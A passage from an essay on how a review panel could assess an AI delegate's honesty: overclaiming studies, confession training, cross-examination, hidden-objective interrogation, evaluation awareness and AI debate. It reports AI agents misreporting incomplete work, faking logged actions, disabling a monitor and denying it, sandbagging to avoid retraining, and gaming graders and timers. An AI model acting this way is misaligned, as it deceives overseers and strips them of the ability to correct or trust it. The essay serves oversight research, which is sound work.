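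People have the same weakness. In classic experiments described in the overview, participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. Courts still let people testify about their reasons, and the panel can let the delegate do the same, as long as the panel treats the answer as a hypothesis. If the delegate says it rejected the cheaper bid because the asphalt was too thin, the panel could resubmit the bid with thicker asphalt and see whether the decision changes.

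### Reports that claim too much

A delegate should find it easier to report what it did than why, since its records show what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report even their actions accurately. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or a collection of mathematical proofs for errors, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Every model could have read all the files at once. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

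The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose an incomplete review.

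Smyth and colleagues built large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates do not apply to easy work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* likewise describes overselling as mostly a problem on larger and harder tasks, which would include two years of repair contracts.

The rate is lower in everyday use but still high. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave software developers and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of another 339 claims that agents took back after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated success. In one case an agent announced that it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then discovered that its new routine discarded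 every instruction it was supposed to run.

Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker that compares an agent's report with its records. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed falsehoods and false alarms, so a panel with complete logs could probably catch many such falsehoods.

The likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. A grader that sees only the final report cannot tell whether the work was finished. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed during training that its answers met the grader's criteria, even where it had left out a required derivation, and the grader could give those answers high marks. Smyth and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their own results but did not test it. They also note that OpenAI had earlier trained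 a model to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet its later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

A delegate could acquire this habit without any interest in keeping its mandate. If its developer trained it on officials' ratings of its monthly summaries, it would learn to write summaries that officials like.

### Misleading on purpose

Intent is hard to establish, but researchers can check whether a model's honesty varies with what it expects to gain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave copies of a model opposite beliefs. Some copies believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and the others believed the reverse. The difference in belief had little effect early in reinforcement learning but a large effect late in training, when the model broke its promises in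 only 9% of cases if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model had to report falsified numbers to succeed, showed the same pattern.

This suggests that an AI might testify honestly if it believed honesty would earn a reward. But a delegate that was honest only for that reason would stop being honest once it believed the panel rewarded good results, as a panel that renews successful delegates does.

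Some agents have also tampered with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which investigated agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and found clear signs of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The city can therefore use its logs to check the delegate only if the delegate cannot write to them.

### How OpenAI trained a model to confess

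OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from everything else. A version of the company's GPT-5 Thinking model answers a request as usual, then receives an instruction to write a confession. The confession lists every explicit and implicit requirement the answer should have met, states whether it met them, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls.

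During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that OpenAI used this procedure for a quarter of the training and kept those examples separate from the ordinary ones.

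The model could also try to fool the confession grader, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. After cheating, it might also have a 50% chance of tricking the confession grader. But it can prove that it cheated by showing how, and if the confession grader accepts that proof more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

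OpenAI tested this argument with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to fool the grader by putting false word counts after them. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model was admitting almost every failure.

OpenAI then ran twelve evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, quoting MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, researchers asked for code that ran impossibly fast, and the model set the timer to zero. In the other, they said they would wipe and retrain the model if it got more than half of ten sums right, so it deliberately got five wrong. It confessed both times. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in eleven of the twelve.

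OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, but a panel would want to know the share of failures that went unconfessed. Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* gives the average probability of a confession as 74.3%. If that refers to answers that broke the rules, the model didn't confess to about a quarter of its failures. Both figures could be correct. For example, if 170 of 1,000 answers broke the rules and the model confessed to 126, the other 44 would be 4.4% of all answers but 26% of the failures.

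The model also confessed to things it had not done. In the five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, 39.2% of answers contained a hallucination that the model admitted and 2.9% contained one it did not admit. In another 11%, the model admitted to a hallucination that had not occurred, so more than one in five of its confessions in these evaluations were false.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, where either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* similarly says that a model cannot confess to a hallucination it believes is true. Nor could a delegate confess to overlooking a contractor's missed deadlines if it never realised the contractor was missing them.

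In January 2026 Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the behaviour as a failure, rather than say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little. Results seemed to get worse on the test involving deliberately wrong answers, but most of these cases proved borderline on inspection. The model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score. A panel reviewing an interested party would particularly want to know that motive.

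Another drawback of the fixed format, which Barak and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may confess honestly to the problems people ask about but never mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

### Did the training make the model more honest?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's confession training made the model more honest. Marks thinks training can correct dishonesty only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied, and OpenAI's tests may not have included any. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and when OpenAI's researchers examined the confessions it had missed at that stage, they found no deliberate omissions. Marks's best guess is that the training made confessions more thorough, which is useful but not the same as making them more honest.

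Marks also had evidence from other experiments, in which a group at Anthropic trained models to report their own deception in situations where they had been lying. The models' average honesty rose from 27% to 52% in five new settings. But when the group tried to create an output reserved for honest statements, the closest equivalent of a confession, the models told the same lies there as elsewhere.

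OpenAI's researchers agreed that they had not chosen their tests to provoke dishonest confessions, but pointed to the experiment with the weak grader, where confessions improved even as the model learned to cheat. They acknowledged that they had not run that experiment without the confession training. They expected that confessions would have been less accurate without it, whereas Marks tentatively expected them to improve anyway. The dispute does not settle what such a model does when it has something to gain by lying in the confession itself, as a delegate does at its own review.

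### Reports outside the confession format

A delegate's report to the city would be more like an ordinary write-up than a confession, and recent write-ups are not encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method. Neither came close to the benchmark, a recent human invention. Both then reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results.

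Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye do not claim to know how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. They say the write-ups described the methods without saying anything directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites cruder cases, including a benchmark whose makers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the work they inspected.

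An AI agent may also directly deny what it did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, during routine work, an OpenAI agent weakened a safeguard that monitored it and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". One incident cannot show how common such denials are. But any review of a delegate would ask whether it had interfered with its own oversight, and this agent gave a false account of that.

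### What an admission costs

Confession training works by letting a model admit misconduct without penalty. A renewal review brings the penalty back, since a delegate that admits it ignored a leaking school roof may lose its mandate as a result. A model that learned to be honest without that risk may not stay honest under it, especially if its honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

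ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours dishonest, malicious AIs as well as honest, benign ones. Renewal decisions could have the same selection effect over time. If cities dismiss delegates for what they admit, those that remain will have either done well or hidden their failures.

The panel could offer immunity by promising to hold an admitted failure against the delegate less, or not at all. How much leniency it must promise depends on how many hidden failures it could find by itself. Suppose it would find one in four. If admitted and discovered failures count equally, a delegate that weighs its chances will keep quiet, because a hidden failure will count against it only a quarter of the time. Admission becomes worthwhile if an admitted failure counts no more than a quarter as much as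 a discovered one. The panel could get the same result by giving admitted failures their normal weight and counting discovered ones four times as heavily.

That may be acceptable for late repairs and small overpayments. It does not work for a failure serious enough to end the mandate by itself, because the panel can refuse renewal only once. A delegate that hides such a failure has a three-in-four chance of keeping its mandate. To make admission as attractive, the panel would have to renew at least three-quarters of the delegates that admitted such a failure.

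Under a narrower immunity, the panel would ignore the admission but could act on evidence from other sources. If the panel may follow up on the admission, the delegate is almost as exposed as before. Otherwise, the panel can act only on what it would have learned anyway, and its members have to disregard something they have heard. The city could instead send admissions to its engineer, who would mend the roof without telling the panel. The school would benefit, but the panel would decide without the most relevant fact. Immunity also must not cover evidence that the panel finds independently, or a delegate could protect itself by confessing to everything at the start.

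Rewarding admissions can also produce false ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models to judge whether programs were correct or buggy, and varied the reward for honestly reporting a bug. It calculated that once the expected reward exceeded about 2.2 times the reward for bluffing, training would also push the models to call correct programs buggy. There was almost no reward level at which honesty rose from the start without this side effect. A panel that rewarded admissions too generously could likewise have to investigate a long list of faults, many of them imaginary.

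A delegate that told the truth regardless of the consequences would need no immunity, but the panel could not identify such a delegate from its testimony alone. With any other delegate, the panel needs to offer less immunity to get an honest answer as its own checks improve. If those checks caught half of all hidden failures instead of a quarter, an admitted failure could carry half the weight of a discovered one, and the panel could refuse renewal to half of the delegates that admitted to a serious failure.

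## What can cross-examination reveal about an AI's testimony?

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness to expose error or falsehood. It can show that the witness saw the event badly, forgot part of it, favours one side or told a different story earlier. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Brougham relied on it as the safeguard when hearing witnesses with a stake in the outcome.

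An AI delegate can have any of these weaknesses. It may never have opened the losing bid, its notes on the award may be incomplete, it stands to lose its mandate, and it may have given the city engineer a different explanation last spring. But experiments on people show how questioning can do harm as well as good.

### What hostile questions do to honest people

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone, while others watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that their partner had seen a slightly different version. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister questioned all of them, knowing that changes to four points in their accounts would help an imaginary client. Nearly three-quarters changed their account on at least one of these points, abandoning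 correct answers as well as incorrect ones. Before the questioning, the students who had talked to a partner were less accurate than the others, but in this small sample the cross-examination removed that difference.

A larger online experiment lets us estimate how useful a changed answer is as evidence. Participants watched a mock crime and answered yes-or-no questions about it, then faced cross-examination-style questions three to five days later. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. But they had started with about three right answers for every wrong one, so they gave up 724 right answers and corrected only 369 wrong ones.

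By these figures, an answer that survived questioning was right about 83% of the time, compared with 77% for all first answers. When a witness changed an answer, the first answer had been right about two times in three, so a judge who accepted the later one would usually have been wrong. Negatively phrased questions did much of the damage by confusing people who remembered the detail well, while leading questions did little harm.

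### Models that give way and models that don't

Language models can also drop a correct answer when somebody objects to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case that researchers found by examining activity inside the model. When a user disputed a correct claim, the model switched to agreeing with the user. As it did so, an internal feature that the researchers had labelled "not legitimate" became active, which suggests that the model detected something wrong with its new answer. One case does not show how often this happens.

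Anthropic also tested the tendency directly by giving models science and mathematics problems in which the user proposed a wrong answer, either neutrally or with pressure to accept it, and counting how often the model still reached the right one. Opus 4.8 did better than earlier Opus and Sonnet models under both conditions, so the weakness varies between models, and developers can probably reduce it.

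Some models have the opposite fault. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 took harmful actions, such as disabling oversight, and then mostly kept denying them under follow-up questions. A panel therefore cannot interpret a delegate's standing by an answer or withdrawing it without knowing how that particular delegate behaves. To find out before the hearing, the panel could ask the delegate about a hundred awards whose facts the invoices establish, and challenge every answer in the same tone. If the delegate withdraws right answers as often as wrong ones, its retractions at the hearing are not evidence that the original answers were wrong.

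### What a panel can do with an AI and not with a person

A panel can start a fresh copy of the delegate for every question. A barrister gets only one attempt at a human witness, who remembers the earlier questions and can see where they were leading. Anthropic audits its models this way, using an AI investigator that can rewind or restart a conversation, so one investigation may contain dozens of separate conversations with the model under test. Anthropic ran about 2,600 investigations on each model.

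The city's panel could ask fifty copies, separately, why the lowest bidder for a school roof lost. If thirty cite the bidder's safety record and twenty cite late paperwork, the panel knows not to rely on any single copy's explanation, however confident. The panel can also vary the wording of a question. One of Anthropic's honesty tests asks a model directly whether something exists, and separately asks how people use it. A model fails if it says the thing doesn't exist when asked directly but accepts the false premise when asked how people use it. The panel could ask one copy whether a contractor finished on time, and ask another what the delegate did after the contractor finished on time.

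Asking several copies of an AI the same question reduces random errors but not errors the copies share. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of a random slip on a question with two possible answers. If the panel asks eleven copies and takes the majority answer, its chance of error falls to about 8%. But if the error comes from a false entry in a file that every copy reads, they will all repeat it, no matter how many the panel asks.

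The most useful questions are those whose answers the panel can check against records the delegate does not hold. For example, the bank has its own list of payments, and the school has a log of the calls it made about its leaking roof. The panel should get the delegate's answer before producing the record, since a delegate that has seen the call log can make its answer match.

The panel can also ask about something that never existed, such as a bid with an invented number. Anthropic describes a model that made up a description of an image nobody had attached, while an internal feature for missing attachments was active. If a delegate explains why it rejected an imaginary bid, its other explanations may also be unreliable.

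### Questioning models about hidden objectives

Li and colleagues tested whether questioning can uncover an aim that a model has been told to hide. A delegate could have such an aim if, for example, a contractor's employee had slipped an instruction into its settings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 four long tasks, each with an ordinary objective and a hidden one. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even when it cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. The other two hidden objectives were to obtain a student's email address and to send a student a suspicious link.

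The researchers produced 20 transcripts of each task with the hidden objective and 20 without it, then questioned the model after it had finished the task. The first question offered two statements, one admitting to hidden goals and one denying them, and they repeated it ten times for each transcript. They scored the results from 0 to 1, with the score falling both when a model with the hidden objective went undetected and when a model without it admitted to hidden goals.

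Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0, because it denied having a hidden objective every time. The researchers then trained a version of it on 770 short examples, none of which mentioned hidden objectives. In half of them the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and admitted it when asked, and in the other half it gave a correct answer and confirmed it. The trained version scored 0.98 and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

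The researchers also tried to learn what the objectives were. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model. Beginning with a choice between two statements and then moving to more open-ended questions worked best, because the model tended to build on its first admission. Starting with an open-ended question produced more denials. Questions about whether the model was causing harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals, partly because an overpriced flight is not obviously harmful.

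With some models, an interrogator can go further by writing the beginning of the answer. When Li and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4 continue from the words "My secret objective is", it revealed every detail on all four tasks. When they also gave it an innocent cover story, the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks, and the model mentioned the cover story in nearly every run. Forcing a model to confess in this way does not seem to ensure that the confession is accurate. The trained GPT-4.1 was harder to divert, and a cover story made no difference on three of the tasks.

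For a renewal review, the score of 0 matters as much as the 0.98. Questioning GPT-4.1 revealed nothing until somebody had altered the model. After the alteration, the model also followed the operator's standing instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%). It may therefore have confessed partly because it was less likely to obey an order to keep quiet, although Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason.

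Li and colleagues also point out that their hidden objectives were written instructions, which the model could repeat. A delegate that had come to favour one contractor through training might have no such instruction to repeat and might be unable to put the preference into words. Their method also depended on what the model believed. When they trained it on hard questions that it consistently got wrong, using admissions that matched the facts but contradicted its beliefs, most of the benefit disappeared. This kind of questioning can therefore, at best, reveal what the witness believes.

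### Reading the file instead of remembering

A delegate built on a language model usually works in separate sessions, and nothing in a session changes the model itself. Unless the developer has since trained it on its own work, the copy that testifies about last year's award knows only what the logs and notes contain. A builder, by contrast, may remember that the bricks for last year's wall arrived late even if she never wrote it down. If the delegate says "I rejected the bid because the guarantee was too short", it may be working that out from the file, as a newly hired official would.

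One of Li and colleagues' tests gives some indirect support for this. They had the trained version answer questions about transcripts that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced. It detected hidden objectives almost as well as when it was questioned about its own work, though it recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by a cover story. So a model can still give useful answers from the transcript of a job it didn't do.

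The delegate has only the file to draw on, so the panel need not worry about fading memory but should look for gaps in the file, which the delegate may fill with plausible reasons. The panel can test for this by giving the same file to a different model. If the second model offers the same explanation, the delegate has added no first-hand knowledge, and the panel should treat the delegate's answer as expert opinion on a document.

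The panel can learn more by rerunning the original decision with the same bids, the same instructions and the version of the model that made the award. If that version picks the same winner in only 12 of 20 runs, confident testimony that the winner was clearly best is hard to believe. The model that testifies may be a newer version that did not make the award, so the city can run this test only if its contract requires the developer to keep old versions.

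### When every copy tells the same story

Judges separate human witnesses so that they cannot adjust their stories to fit one another, and agreement between them is then some evidence that the stories are true. Copies of an AI delegate can give matching stories without communicating, because they are the same model reading the same file. If one copy would find a certain excuse the most convincing, the others probably would too, so fifty matching answers may be no stronger evidence than one.

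Contradictions are also becoming rarer. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview behave more consistently than weaker Claude models when an investigator varies the wording of a situation, and that their behaviour matches their stated views more closely. This helps a panel because what it learns from one copy is more likely to hold for the next. But a cross-examiner who relies on catching the witness in contradictions will find fewer of them, whether the testimony is true or false.

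### A witness that knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic measured it by asking Opus 4.8, at the end of a conversation, how likely it was that the conversation had been an artificial test. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones by Anthropic's employees, but it was worse at recognizing tests that continued a real session using working software tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently and found that it distinguished real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for the model's predecessor.

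A model may be aware of something it does not mention. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Anthropic calls its method for detecting these signs preliminary and does not trust it for exact rates.

Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, using 200 simulated scenarios to see whether that awareness affects behaviour. The model then deceived users and left out important facts more often. Suppressing unrelated signals had a similar but smaller effect, and the procedure lowered the quality of the model's output, so some of the change may not be due to awareness. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may make the model modestly more honest, forthright and thorough.

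A renewal hearing is obviously a test, so a delegate does not have to guess whether it is being evaluated. If Anthropic's reading is correct, its testimony there may be somewhat more candid than the reports it wrote during the two years, when it was less likely to think anyone was checking. The panel should therefore compare the testimony with those reports, and should not treat candour at the hearing as proof that the reports were candid.

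The city could also plant test bids among the real ones during the term. The tests can work even if the delegate recognises most of them. Suppose one bid in a hundred is a test, and the delegate classifies tests and real bids correctly 79% of the time. Out of 10,000 bids, it would recognise 79 of the 100 tests but would also suspect 2,079 real bids. A delegate that behaved well only when suspicious would misbehave on the other 21 tests, which is enough for the city to notice. Tests that the delegate always recognised would not reveal this misbehaviour, so the city should build its tests from real bids.

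### How courts treat machines that cannot take the stand

Courts already hear a good deal of evidence from machines that nobody can swear in or cross-examine, such as breath analysers and facial recognition programs. Andrea Roth, an American law professor, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some of this evidence depends on the credibility of its source, much as human testimony does. A machine's output can be false by design, unclear, or based on poor analysis of the data. Roth proposed safeguards for these faults, including rules for designing and operating the machine, access for the opposing side before trial, and in some cases required corroboration.

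American rule-makers have tried a narrower approach. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party could avoid that requirement by presenting an AI's output through a technician who only ran the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that it drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same standards to machine output offered without an expert. The committee thought the rule against hearsay, which generally stops a witness from repeating someone else's statement as proof that it is true, probably would not help. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and in the committee's view an AI process cannot be cross-examined.

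Public comment on the draft ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no need for a rule yet, others said AI evidence was already reaching criminal trials without an expert, and most found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

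Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that it would take more than three years for any version to take effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs such rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

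Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by an AI. Courts could then use the existing hearsay framework to decide which statements to admit. In the abstract of his article, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

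Both proposals deal mainly with an AI whose output somebody else brings to court. A delegate can attend its own review and answer questions for as long as the panel likes, so the committee's remark that an AI cannot be cross-examined is not literally true of it. But each answer is more output from the same system, so further answers cannot establish that the system is reliable. The committee's new draft would require an expert at that point. A city panel is not a federal court and would not be bound by the rule, but it could adopt the same requirement. It could call an engineer who had checked a sample of the delegate's answers against the bank's and the schools' records and could say how many were correct.

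## Do judges decide better when a rival AI argues back?

Questioning a delegate works only if the panel knows what to ask. A second AI could study the same bids and invoices and tell the panel where the delegate's account is wrong. Researchers call this arrangement debate and have mostly studied it as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people judging them.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original version of AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and that AI wins while the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false.

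### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places, because each AI picks the objection most likely to win.

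A short debate can settle a dispute about many records without the panel checking them all. Suppose the delegate handled 1,024 repairs and claims that 40 were late, but the true number is 90. The rival disputes the total, so the delegate has to say how many were late in the first 512 repairs and how many in the rest. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and the rival picks that one for the next round. After ten halvings, one repair remains, and the panel only has to check its date. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

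They also proved a general theorem in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge checks one AI's answer, it can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two AIs debate perfectly over polynomially many turns, a suitable judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

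The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never misreads the final statement. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy. It does not show that people can follow such debates or that training will produce AIs that find the winning arguments. Their only experiment was small and tested a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing them. Both AIs could see the whole image and neither could fake a pixel, so the pixels were verifiable evidence.

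### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The rival in the example of the late repairs knows which half of the count is false, but a rival may not always know this. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

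Suppose the delegate uses 1,000 linked calculations to argue that a cheap road surface will last ten years. The rival doubts this because similar roads have cracked. One of the calculations is wrong, but they all look sound, and neither AI can tell which one it is. If the rules require the rival to name the faulty step, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly, so the delegate almost always wins with a false conclusion.

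Earlier theory avoided this difficulty by assuming very powerful debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original framework might require the honest side to take exponentially many steps. Their rules let that side win in polynomially many steps, even against a liar that uses exponentially many, but apply to a narrower class of problems.

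The same three researchers addressed hidden errors directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to name the false one. The prover may challenge an estimate as too high or too low, but it cannot reliably gain from a challenge if it cannot tell which claim is false.

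The protocol works only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the estimates. If each of the 1,000 calculations is 99.9% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. At 99.99% each, the chance is 90%. No estimator could justify choosing between 99.9% and 99.99%, so the protocol gives no guarantee for an argument like the delegate's.

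*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes two further weaknesses: the 2025 guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does. Under the paper's own rules, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, because the second AI is allowed to reject an argument for being too fragile.

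Their example involves published papers, but the same reasoning applies to roads. Suppose the delegate claims that most of 99 repaired roads are sound, and lists 66 of them. If the claim is false, at most 49 roads are sound, so at least 17 on the list are not. A rival that inspects ten listed roads at random has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one. If the delegate lists only 50, a single bad road would overturn the majority, and the rival might have to inspect all 50 to find it. The new rules let the rival reject that argument outright. A panel could similarly give no weight to a conclusion that one undetected error would reverse.

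### One AI or two?

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy resembles a review where the panel hears only the delegate. These experiments measure whether judges reach the right answer, whereas economists' case for using two partisans instead of one investigator depended largely on how to pay them.

In early studies from 2023 and 2024, debate could beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the right passage. That benefit still matters to a panel, which cannot read two years of files.

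*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about the topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each had three turns of up to 100 words.

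Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right at first and 53 at the end. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, although judges became more confident. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point difference in final accuracy could be chance with groups of this size, so the improvement within the debate group is better evidence for debate.

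In another experiment, the judges read a debate and then answered a related question that the debate had not covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before reading it, but the gain was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The researchers asked 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics were also more accurate after debate (69.0%) than after consultancy (64.3%), but that difference was not significant.

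The danger of hearing only one AI is clearest when the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these judges kept the right answer. If a panel correctly suspected the delegate of ignoring a leaking roof, the delegate might likewise talk the panel out of its suspicion.

### Panels and AI judges

A renewal panel has several members, and Carro and colleagues also examined group decisions by combining individual judges' answers into votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score for human judges. Confidence was informative after a debate, since answers given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

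Groups that discussed the question after the debate did not become more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This suggests that panel members should record their own verdicts and confidence before they confer.

However, a majority vote among weak judges is reliable only if the panel is large. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 61% of the time. The panel would need about 70 members to be right 90% of the time, and more if they tended to make the same mistakes.

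AI judges are cheaper, but their results were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting belief, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little.

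The researchers also built panels of AI judges and used instructions to give some members a false belief. In three-member panels made of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. Requiring one-model panels to agree lowered their accuracy, and enlarging panels from three members to seven did not reliably help.

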